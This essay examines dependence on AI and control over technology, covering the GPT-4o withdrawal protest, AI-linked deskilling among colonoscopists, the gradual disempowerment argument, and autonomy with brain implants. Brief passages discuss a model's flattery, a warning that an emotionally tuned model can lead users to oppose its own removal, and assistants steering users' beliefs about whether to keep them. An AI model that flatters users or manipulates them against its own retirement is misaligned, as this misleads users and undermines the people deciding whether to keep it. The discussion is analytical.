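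Suppose a translator finishes 10 pages a day before she starts using AI, and 16 with it. After two years she switches it off and manages only 8. Of the 8 pages she has lost, 6 were the AI's contribution, and losing those only returns her to where she began. The other 2 are due to lost skill, which leaves her worse off than if she had never started using AI. Even if she had kept her skill, she might earn less than she used to. If other translators' use of AI has halved the price of a page, she now earns for 10 pages what she used to earn for 5.

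These effects of stopping matter for caution, the condition in Carey and Everitt's model that a person can stop a system without ending up below a neutral level. If that level is the translator's position before she adopted AI, lost performance alone does not violate the condition, but the other three effects can. Distress may fade and skill may return with practice, so she can sometimes reduce both by stopping gradually, though this does not help her with competitors.

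### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without advance notice (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). OpenAI told VentureBeat that it did this so users would no longer have to pick a model for each task.

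Users complained so loudly that Sam Altman promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could choose it again, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a post in which he called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people relied on in their work. He also thought that some people were more attached to particular AI models than people had been to earlier technology.

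*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One user had treated it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. Another had given the assistant a name and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Many users were angry that nobody had asked them. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% also appealed to users' rights or demanded a say, compared with 15% of the others. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write for an audience may exaggerate, so these figures describe the protesters, not ChatGPT users in general.

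The protest continued after GPT-4o returned. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional bond, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Very few posts were mainly about finding an alternative.

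On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to adapt and preferred its warmth. The company said that newer models now had better personalities and let users adjust their tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It said that retiring GPT-4o would free it to improve the models most people used. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that posting under the hashtag peaked around the retirement date and that some users were building their own versions of the model.

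Judging by the 0.1% figure, most people moved on without much trouble, but the figure understates how many of those with a choice still wanted GPT-4o, because only paying users could select it. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. With more than 700 million people using ChatGPT each week, even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people.

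GPT-4o's users resisted its withdrawal and kept it available for about six more months, though there is no sign that the model itself did anything to prevent its removal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, making their attachment itself a safety problem. GPT-4o's history gives this warning some support. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update because it made the model too flattering, and it later listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. The people who rely on a model too heavily are likely to object most if a company withdraws it for that reason.

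Users who protested the loss of GPT-4o may still have sound objections. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* suggests reading the protest as grief rather than a rational assessment of the new model's abilities. But some users had lost a tool they worked with, and people can grieve for a model and also be right that its replacement suits them less well. Daring Fireball, which found GPT-4o's flattery transparently phony, agreed that paying customers could reasonably expect some notice before a model was removed, but not that old models would stay available forever.

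People's dependence delayed the shutdown but did not prevent it. OpenAI had a replacement it preferred, and its users bore most of the burden of switching. An organisation that relies on AI for its own work would bear more of that burden itself.

### Doctors who work without their AI

A hospital is one such organisation. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors' unaided work after four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on.

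The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined with the AI off. This was a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the effect.

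In the same later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients examined with the AI on. A manager who looked only at current results would see the AI adding about 3 percentage points and would want to keep it, although the doctors had done at least as well before they had it. If the fall in unaided detection was real and the AI caused it, switching the AI off would no longer be enough to restore the hospitals' original detection rate.

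There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused all of the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. He also doubted that doctors with such long experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that their habits might have changed instead. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest at the start, which might partly be chance, since unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

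van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published letter, propose "skill reallocation" as another explanation. Doctors with a reliable AI may practise spotting growths less and pay more attention to, say, inspecting every fold of the bowel. The letter considers this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails, and recommends regular practice with it off. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a source of hypotheses and not a definitive result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of such a loss, *Augmentation or erosion?* being limited to what its own search turned up.

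Whether skill returns is a separate question. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

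| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may fade once the AI is gone. Their results fit that explanation but do not establish it, because they did not measure the doctors' unaided performance during the months of AI use and so could not see whether skill fell and then recovered. The AI also had no measurable benefit for the experienced Norwegian doctors, who may never have come to rely on it.

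The study could also have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. A three-year study of 53 endoscopists by Taishi Okumura and colleagues is more reassuring. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the doctors who had been good at finding adenomas went on improving in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a small loss caused by the AI.

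On this evidence, AI may make experienced doctors less attentive on days without it, but nobody has shown that this effect is permanent. Hospitals can limit the effect fairly cheaply by scheduling some examinations without AI and recording those results separately.

### When nobody can afford to stop alone

A hospital can switch off its AI for a day without losing patients to a rival, but a company in a competitive market may lose customers if it does the same. Suppose two firms each earn 10 when neither uses AI. If only one uses it, that firm earns 15 and the other earns 3. If both use it, each earns 8, because both have paid for AI and neither has won customers from the other. Each firm earns more with AI whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up earning less than before. A firm that then stops alone falls from 8 to 3, although both would return to 10 if they stopped together.

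If AI also makes the firms more productive, so that each earns 12 when both use it, an agreement to stop would cost each of them 2. They would have no commercial reason to sign it, even if the AI was seriously harming someone else.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that something like this could happen to whole societies, even if no AI system rebels or deceives anyone. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI does most of the work and brings in most of the revenue, that reason weakens, much as it can in countries that depend on oil revenue.

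People could still vote and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these controls to weaken too. People who no longer earn wages may have little to spend, and AI may produce much of what voters read. The changes could also reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence politics, and governments could then relax the rules that slow those companies down. Each decision might be sensible for whoever made it. By the time people wanted to reverse the process, their institutions might depend too heavily on AI to stop it, and the public might have too little influence to make them.

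AI systems loyal to their users would help people keep their influence, since people could ask them to warn of any loss and help reverse it. A common argument is that this would prevent the problem, but loyalty to individual users does not remove the competition between them. An AI that faithfully serves a company will help it beat its rivals, and a citizen's loyal AI can do less for her if she has little money and few allies. Similarly, the richer side in a lawsuit may have the advantage even when every party has a loyal lawyer.

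Another reply is that people can have power without being needed for work. Pensioners no longer produce much, yet governments court them because they vote, and shareholders control companies in which they have never worked. This objection is serious because it shows that law can protect people's influence after their economic usefulness has gone. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that today's pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work, and that laws protecting votes and property need institutions willing to enforce them. Nobody can settle this from history, since no society has yet run mostly without human labour.

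Countries have also given up profitable technologies together. They agreed under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, although refrigerators and many other products relied on them. Manufacturers had or soon found substitutes, which made the agreement much easier to keep. It is harder to think of a substitute for AI in general, but a country might well replace one dangerous system with a safer one. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a plausible account of how incentives could leave societies unable to stop using AI, but it does not show how strong those incentives will be or how fast they will take effect.

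### Glasses, writing and advisers

People can depend on a thing without being controlled by it. A very short-sighted woman may be unable to drive or recognise her friends without glasses, but her glasses do not control her. Modern societies would collapse without writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who feared that writing would make people forgetful. The king may have been right about memory, but people who write things down still control their own lives. Gutoreva and colleagues note that aids such as writing and numeracy have often led people to reorganise and specialise their mental work, without making them worse thinkers.

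Unlike writing, a commercial assistant has an owner. Suppose the woman with the assistant would lose time worth $50 a month if she gave it up. If she has no alternative, the company that makes it can raise the monthly price by almost $50, or make changes she dislikes about as much, before she has a reason to leave. This gives the company power over her even if the assistant's advice is always honest. The company would lose most of that power if a rival offered an equally good assistant and she could take her records with her.

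Unlike a pair of glasses, the assistant can also advise her on whether to keep it. Gutoreva and colleagues point out that generative AI explains, weighs alternatives and recommends what to do, whereas earlier tools supported narrower tasks. Glasses affect their owner's opinion of them only by letting her see. She can take them off, look at a street sign and find out at once what she would lose.

Dependence increases what a person would really lose by giving up an AI assistant, but the assistant's advice can also change what she believes she would lose. Suppose an assistant does a woman 8 units of harm a month by making her quarrels worse, and she would lose 5 units of useful help a month without it. She should stop using it, but if it persuades her that she would lose 10, she will keep it. If she really would lose 10, she is right to keep it, and she is no less in control than someone who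 keeps her glasses. An outsider who sees only that she refuses to stop can't tell whether she has been misled.

The AI in the Polish centres marked spots on a screen and could not influence the decision to keep it, so the hospitals could compare results with the system on and off. GPT-4o, by contrast, could discuss its own retirement with anyone who asked. Wu reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch of GPT-5. It is unclear whether such conversations persuaded anyone to join the protest.

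People have long relied on advisers who profit from being kept on. A therapist who charges by the session, for example, loses income by telling a patient that he no longer needs therapy. Professional codes, supervision and second opinions make this conflict of interest manageable, and similar measures could help with AI. But a patient usually sees a therapist for an hour a week and spends the rest of the week among people who don't profit from the therapy. Someone who consults an AI assistant all day has less time away from it to consider whether they still need it.

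## Whose decision counts when an implant changes the person deciding

Someone who suspects that a chat assistant influences her too much can put her phone away for a weekend and think it over. A person with an implant that stimulates her brain may not have that option, because the stimulation affects her judgment when the device is on and her untreated illness affects it when the device is off. Doctors have faced such cases since at least 2004, and devices that adjust themselves make the problem harder.

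### Stimulation that adjusts itself

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places electrodes far below the surface of the brain and connects them to a battery-powered stimulator under the skin of the chest. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders that drugs no longer control. Nobody knows exactly how it works. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) reports one hypothesis, that the current inhibits nearby brain cells much as a small injury would, but only while it flows. Most effects therefore fade within hours of switching the stimulator off, although the electrodes leave some permanent scarring.

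A clinician sets the strength of the current in a conventional stimulator, and it stays the same until somebody changes it. Patients can often turn the device on and off themselves, but they depend on their doctors for most other settings. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, point out that this gives them less control than patients on medication, who can take fewer pills without asking anyone.

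A closed-loop or adaptive stimulator makes many of the adjustments itself. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* (Lu and Miao, 2026) divides this work into sensing, decoding and stimulation. In Parkinson's disease, the electrodes measure beta waves (13 to 30 cycles a second), which tend to be stronger when the patient is stiff and slow. Software estimates the patient's state from these waves and raises or lowers the current when their strength crosses set thresholds. One cycle takes roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds, which leaves no time to consult the patient about each change.

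In January 2025 a patient at Amsterdam UMC became the first in the world to receive adaptive stimulation for such a disorder outside a study, according to SmartHealth's *Elektroden geven prikkel als brein er zelf om vraagt* (2025). The following month, the US Food and Drug Administration approved Medtronic's adaptive system for Parkinson's disease. The evidence that adaptive stimulation works better than constant stimulation is encouraging but limited. Lu and Miao cite a study of five patients whose movement improved 35% more with adaptive stimulation, and another study, of 62 patients, in which it controlled movement about equally well with fewer side effects.

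Stimulation for depression is still experimental. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes the first patient whom the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano treated, in 2003. When they turned on the current at one spot, she felt a sudden calm, like noticing the first shoots of spring, which vanished when they turned it off. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* reports that 10 of 25 patients improved significantly in one later trial, but researchers stopped two larger trials early because interim results showed no significant difference between active stimulation and the control condition.

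Widge, Malone and Dougherty (2018), in *Closing the Loop on Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, blame these failures on trials that did not aim the current at a measurable brain response. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, have tried to aim it that way. According to *Proceedings of the Eighth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, they put ten temporary electrodes in each patient's brain for ten days to find a place to stimulate and a signal that tracks that person's depression. They then implant a permanent device that responds to the signal. One patient had a rapid and lasting remission, but a single success can't show how many others would benefit.

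### The patient who chose mania

The best-known case of an implant that affected its user's judgement involved a conventional stimulator. In *Manipulation of mental competence*, Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues (2004) describe a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease. The stimulation made him manic three years after it began. He had delusions of grandeur, behaved chaotically and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his insight and judgement came back, but he could no longer leave his bed.

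No setting of the implant let the patient both think clearly and move well. Leentjens and two colleagues explained in 2017 that the gap between the settings that restored his movement and those that made him manic had narrowed as his disease advanced. He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but severely disabled, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself.

His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent only then. He chose to have it on, and he entered a chronic psychiatric ward at his own wish, under a legal commitment.

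They had to judge the man's competence, which did not require believing that he was his real self only without stimulation. In England and Wales, for example, competence legally depends on whether a patient can understand, remember and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision. Meier and D'Sa stress that stimulation can help with this as well as hinder it. They imagine a woman with epilepsy who can weigh a complex decision only while her stimulator prevents seizures. Doctors should ask her with the device on. If a patient seems unable to decide, Meier and D'Sa recommend changing the state of the device at least once before concluding that he can't.

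Glannon argues in *Stimulating brains, altering minds* that the Dutch patient's desperation to move as he lay in bed does not show that he was unable to choose freely. In Glannon's view, neither desperation nor mild depression makes someone incompetent, and there is no obvious sign that the man's emotions distorted his reasoning. Reasonable people also differ on such a decision. Glannon contrasts him with Sigmund Freud, who had painful mouth cancer for years and refused strong painkillers almost to the end so that he could think clearly.

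Glannon is more concerned that the man, by making an autonomous choice, immediately lost the ability to reconsider it. Glannon thinks the doctors therefore had a duty to offer to stop the stimulation later and ask him again. If he competently refused this offer in advance, they would have to respect that too. Such reviews are a good way to keep the decision open, but each one would leave him bedridden again for at least a few hours.

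Such cases are extreme, and many patients may never have to make a choice like his. *Losing Meaning* notes that researchers still disagree about how far stimulation changes people's personality or autonomy.

### Asking the same question twice

The Dutch case was easy in one respect, because the patient was competent in only one state. Meier and D'Sa also consider patients who are competent in both states but give different answers. They imagine Ruth, whose stimulator relieves her Parkinson's disease but lowers her mood. She then develops bowel cancer. A simple operation would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place, while a harder one might remove it. She understands the facts equally well in both states, but she thinks the harder operation is too risky when the stimulator is on and feels able to face it when the stimulator is off.

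Meier and D’Sa propose five ways to proceed:

| What the doctors could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Follow the answer she gives in her usual state | Her usual setting may change later |
| Follow her latest answer | It may come from a state she is seldom in |
| Follow her earliest answer | She has had the least time to think, and the law lets her change her mind |
| Show her the reasons she gave in the other state and ask again | She has no neutral state from which to compare them |
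| Change the treatments on offer until she gives the same answer twice | She may have few real options left |

They don't say which decision should count, because they think that would require settling what a person's true self is. But showing Ruth her own earlier reasons seems the best place to start. She might notice that she had the same facts on both occasions and that only her confidence about recovering had changed. This would not tell her which mood to trust, but she would at least know where her two judgments differed. However, patients often can't separate the effect of the current from their own reasoning. The method also takes a lot of clinicians' time, and a competent patient may refuse to have her device switched off for the comparison.

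Following the decision a patient makes in their usual state would have been a bad rule for the Dutch patient, who was usually manic. The rule makes sense only if the patient is competent in that state.

Turning a stimulator off also doesn't always return patients to how they were before it. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a patient who stayed manic long after doctors stopped the current. One patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which causes intrusive thoughts and rituals people can't control, turned off his stimulator to save the battery and relapsed completely within 24 hours, according to *Integrating precision medicine in the study and clinical treatment*. Another, described in *Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient*, was still free of symptoms when his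 psychiatrist discovered that the battery had run out long before. An answer a patient gives with the device off may therefore reflect the illness, a lasting effect of the treatment, or neither.

### The patient who wanted to be a little happier

In 2012 the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues described a 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and anxiety. He had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. After a battery change, Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate his feelings from 1 to 10, as Nautilus recounts:

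| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | About normal | About normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts. The next day, before going home, the man asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people need room for their mood to rise and fall. The man gave in, but he soon stopped coming to his check-ups.

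Unlike the Dutch patient, he made his request in a fairly normal mood, so the doctors could not dismiss it as a product of the current. Synofzik and his colleagues argued instead that doctors need not go beyond therapeutic levels just because a patient wants them to, and compared this to heart pacemakers, which patients don't set themselves. Lone Frank objects in Nautilus that few people understand heart rhythms, but everyone is an expert on their own mood.

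Frank is right that the patient knew best how he felt, but the patient was less able to predict how he would behave after a month at 4 volts. Seven of the 18 OCD patients interviewed for *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* recalled hypomania, a milder form of mania, for about two days after a change of settings. Most of them enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) reports on two Parkinson's patients who had no complaints and did not realise they were hypomanic. Their families noticed, and the doctors stopped the hypomania by adjusting the current. A patient's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a setting is good for him.

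A case reported in 1986 shows a risk of giving patients full control of an implant. An American woman with chronic pain could adjust her own stimulator and found that it gave her erotic pleasure. Over two years she neglected her family and her hygiene, sometimes stimulated herself all day, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. This is a single case involving a different condition and implant, but it explains why manufacturers might limit what patients can change.

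The German patient's request for more stimulation also differs from a request to switch a device off. A competent patient may normally refuse a treatment for any reason, but a doctor does not have to provide any treatment a patient wants. Synofzik could respect the man's right to stop the stimulation and still decline to increase it.

### The mourner whose device suppresses grief

The German patient at least knew what he was asking for, and his doctor explained the refusal. An adaptive stimulator can change someone's mood without any such discussion. Lavazza (2018), in *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity*, extends a real case to imagine a woman with such a device for depression. At a dear friend's funeral, she realises that she isn't really sad and that she has said and done something inappropriate. The other mourners find her cold. The device had detected what looked like worsening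 depression and counteracted it, as its designers intended.

A better sensor might not help. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, doubts that a device could reliably tell depression from ordinary sadness by brain activity. Psychiatrists disagree about where the line is. Until 2013 the standard American diagnostic manual excluded recently bereaved people from a diagnosis of major depression, but its current edition does not. Richter would like the device to ask the user before each stimulation, but accepts that this is impractical if there are several a day. A severely depressed person might also lack the will to say yes.

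The woman did agree to the treatment once, but Rainey and Erden (2020) worry in *Correcting the Brain?* that with a closed-loop device, this early decision keeps governing her later states of mind. A driver who changes her mind can turn back, but a device that maintains the state the woman and her doctors chose at the start may make it harder for her to change her mind in the first place.

Antidepressants raise a similar concern, since a pill taken in the morning may blunt grief that afternoon. But the device, unlike a pill, increases its effect because she is grieving. A button that kept the device's current steady for a day would help, but only if she thought to press it before the funeral.

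People who develop these devices share some of the worry. For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020) interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all from adaptive stimulation trials, and 57% raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation. One researcher feared that a device might mistake a patient's happiness during a weekend at a family wedding for hypomania and bring the patient's depression back. Another suggested that the device could announce that it was about to turn itself down and let the patient override it. A third thought patients should be able to turn a device on or off but not adjust the current, because stimulating the reward system invites abuse.

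The 57% is the share of researchers who mentioned the subject in interviews that included specific questions about automatic adjustment. It doesn't measure how many patients lose control, or how many of them mind.

### Endorsement, history and trusted others

Doctors can judge from a patient's competence when to ask what the patient wants, but not always which answer is the patient's own. Philosophers have several theories of what makes a wish someone's own, and three are relevant to these cases.

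Harry Frankfurt's theory is about what people want to want. His example is an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. If he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he does not endorse. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* applies this theory to patients who lose control of their impulses under deep brain stimulation. One 64-year-old man attacked hospital staff and his own family, and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression varied with the strength of the current.

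The Dutch patient's choice passes Frankfurt's test because, with the stimulation off, he wanted it on and had thought about what that would mean. But a manic man may also wholeheartedly endorse his desires, including a desire to spend money he does not have. Frankfurt's theory by itself gives no reason to prefer what he endorses in one state to what he endorses in the other. This gap doesn't matter much as long as he wants stimulation in both states. But if he demanded to leave the ward while manic, his doctors would need some other reason to give more weight to what he had said before.

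In John Christman's theory, whether a desire is someone's own depends on how it came about. Roughly, a desire is someone's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on its history, as long as nothing distorts that reflection. In a passage that Lavazza quotes, Christman describes autonomy as living by motives that are not "the product of manipulative or distorting external forces".

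The Dutch patient chose stimulation because he had experienced being unable to leave his bed, and he could easily accept that his choice came from that experience. The desires he had while manic came from a side effect of the current. He accepted the mania so that he could move, but that does not mean he accepted whatever he might want while manic. On Christman's theory, his doctors could honour his choice of stimulation and still stop him from running up new debts. This seems the right result, and Frankfurt's theory does not lead to it as directly.

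A desire with an electrical cause is not necessarily foreign to the person who has it. Lavazza reports an argument by the philosopher Marya Schechtman that a personality change caused directly by stimulation disrupts someone's identity in a way that natural development does not. Critics reply that this confuses what is natural with what is good. A woman whose hope returns because of an electrode may be happy with that history and feel that her depression had distorted her. The imagined mourner would probably accept the same device's effect on most days but reject it at the funeral.

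Kraemer (2013), in *Authenticity or autonomy?*, argues that respecting a patient's autonomy, in the sense of mental competence, can conflict with respecting his authenticity, because he might feel most himself when he is least competent. Richter cautions that Kraemer's conclusions about patients rest on one person's testimony. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (2017) ties authenticity to a person's values over time, which at least gives doctors something to consider besides how the patient feels today.

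Sara Goering and colleagues offer a relational account, in which people normally decide and act with the support of others. A friend may remind someone what she cares about, or tell her that she has not been herself lately. On this view, a patient with an adaptive device should work with people she trusts to understand what its effects mean. This could help because others may notice a change that the patient misses, as the families of the two hypomanic Parkinson's patients did.

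On the relational view, people who knew the Dutch patient well would help him decide, though the decision would remain his. Before he chose, they could describe what he had been like when manic, which he might not remember accurately, and tell him whether they would visit him on the ward. If he later seemed to be suffering, they could ask the doctors to review the decision.

Relatives also have their own interests. His family might have preferred the nursing home because it would protect their savings. Meier and D'Sa note that a competent patient must consent before doctors involve a relative, and that involving one adds further influences to the decision. *Deep brain stimulation, authenticity and value* (2017) advises families to give patients room to work out what shared values mean to them, because values imposed from outside can be alienating. A husband who is used to a quiet, depressed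 wife may sincerely believe that the lively woman with the implant is not really her.

All three theories support the decision the Dutch patient made with the stimulation off, but they differ on how to treat any later wishes. Christman's theory gives the clearest reason to discount some of his manic wishes. Trusted people are often in the best position to notice that something has gone wrong. With either approach, he still needs a period when he is competent enough to hear what those people have noticed and answer for himself.

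### Interfaces that finish a sentence or a movement

An implant that only reads the brain can still change what its user says or does, because its software must guess her intention from incomplete signals.

MIT's *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on brain interfaces, describes a speech implant developed by Francis Willett and colleagues. It records from parts of the brain that control movement while a paralysed person tries to speak. One program estimates which speech sounds the person is attempting, and a language model turns the sounds into sentences. In 2023, the system produced 62 words a minute and got about 24% of them wrong. A system that Nicholas Card and colleagues described in 2024 got about 3% wrong.

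The language model corrects errors by favouring what people usually say. Suppose a man tries to say "I hate the soup", and his brain signals fit "hate" twice as well as "had". If the language model rates "I had the soup" as ten times more common, the combined odds are five to one in favour of "had". The device then says "I had the soup", and his nurse has no reason to doubt it, whereas a garbled word would have made her ask again. He may also need the same device to correct the mistake.

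Richter thinks people can safely delegate such low-level work to a machine if doing so increases their control overall, as it does for someone who could not otherwise speak. Delegation becomes a problem when the machine starts choosing goals in ways the user can't understand or interrupt. Correcting a misheard sound is safe by this standard, but proposing a whole reply to a visitor is closer to the limit. A person who can produce only a few words a minute has a strong reason to accept a reply that is nearly what she meant. In the writing experiments, healthy people's opinions shifted even when they used none of the assistant's suggestions.

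AI can complete movements as well. In 2025 Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues tested an AI "copilot" with a paralysed man who controlled a computer cursor and a robotic arm through electrodes on his scalp. The copilot inferred where he was trying to move the cursor or arm and helped him move it there. He hit targets on the screen at almost four times his unaided rate, and he could move blocks with the arm, which he couldn't do alone. But if the copilot infers the wrong block, he has to work against it to reach the right one, so a user needs a quick way to reject its guess.

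### Unlocking and vetoing

Before a user can correct a speech device, she needs to control when it listens. A study by Erin Kunz and colleagues, published in August 2025, found that a decoder in the brain's movement areas can pick up some words a person only imagines saying. Four people with severe paralysis imagined speaking without trying to move, and this produced signals similar to those of attempted speech, but weaker. The researchers could also detect numbers that participants counted silently during another task. The MIT essay is therefore too optimistic when it argues that such a decoder leaves private thoughts untouched because it picks up only what the person is trying to say aloud.

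Kunz and colleagues tested an imagined keyword as a safeguard. The device decoded inner speech only after the user had thought the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98% of the time. The keyword acts as a switch that a person who can't move can operate by thought alone, but it protects her only until she unlocks the device. After that, a stray thought could still come out as speech, so she also needs an equally reliable way to lock the device again and a chance to approve a sentence before anyone hears it.

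People have less time to approve a movement. Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) asked people to press a pedal whenever they liked while a light was green. A computer monitored their brain activity for the readiness potential, a signal that builds up a second or more before a voluntary movement, and turned the light red when it detected one. People then tried not to press. They could cancel the movement if the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement began. If it turned red later, they usually started to move, though they could sometimes stop before pressing the pedal.

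The experiment shows that a person can still cancel a movement after her brain has started preparing for it. Seeing the red light and reacting to it probably takes up part of the 200 milliseconds, so someone who changes her mind without a signal may be able to stop even later.

A device that acts on early signals could take this chance away. If a robotic arm starts to move half a second before its user would have moved her own, she loses the last 300 milliseconds in which she could have cancelled. Designers can give her the time back by making the arm wait, which makes it slower, or by letting it begin with a small movement that she can easily reverse. A speech device can show the sentence on a screen before saying it aloud. An adaptive stimulator can't offer a similar chance to cancel, because it may finish adjusting the current before its user could react. The user can only decide beforehand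 how far the current may vary and when the device must hold it steady.

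## Whether control can be fixed in advance or shared with other people

A user who cannot intervene in time can still decide beforehand what a device may do. The same approach might help when she has time to intervene but cannot rely on her judgement. Control would then depend on her earlier judgement, her judgement after a break, another person, or a measurement.

Suppose Martin, a retired surveyor, pays $600 a year for an AI assistant that manages his savings of $200,000. It pays his bills, moves money between investments and, each December, advises him on whether to renew his subscription. Its maker earns money if he does. For two years it has recommended renewal, for reasons he found sensible. He could protect that decision in four ways:

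| Arrangement | Martin's version | Whose judgement it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Precommitment | Before signing up, he writes that he will cancel if a plain savings plan would have left him $1,000 better off over the year | His own, from before he had the assistant |
| Scheduled break | He manages his money himself every November | His own, after a month without it |
| Second person | His sister Elena can pause the assistant for 14 days | Hers |
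| Automatic stop | Payments halt if a month's spending is 25% above normal | That of whoever chose the threshold |

### A decision made in advance

Precommitment is a decision that binds one's later self, or authorises others to act, in case one's judgement becomes impaired. In a psychiatric advance directive, for example, someone writes down while she is well how she wants doctors to treat her if she becomes too ill to decide. A woman with bipolar disorder might ask them to admit her to hospital at the first signs of mania, even if she objects at the time.

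A directive that overrides later objections is often called a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without swimming to his death. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) describes the Dutch Parkinson's patient who chose stimulation and mania as having made a kind of Ulysses contract. He gave up his ability to make competent decisions later so that he could leave his bed, which mattered most to him.

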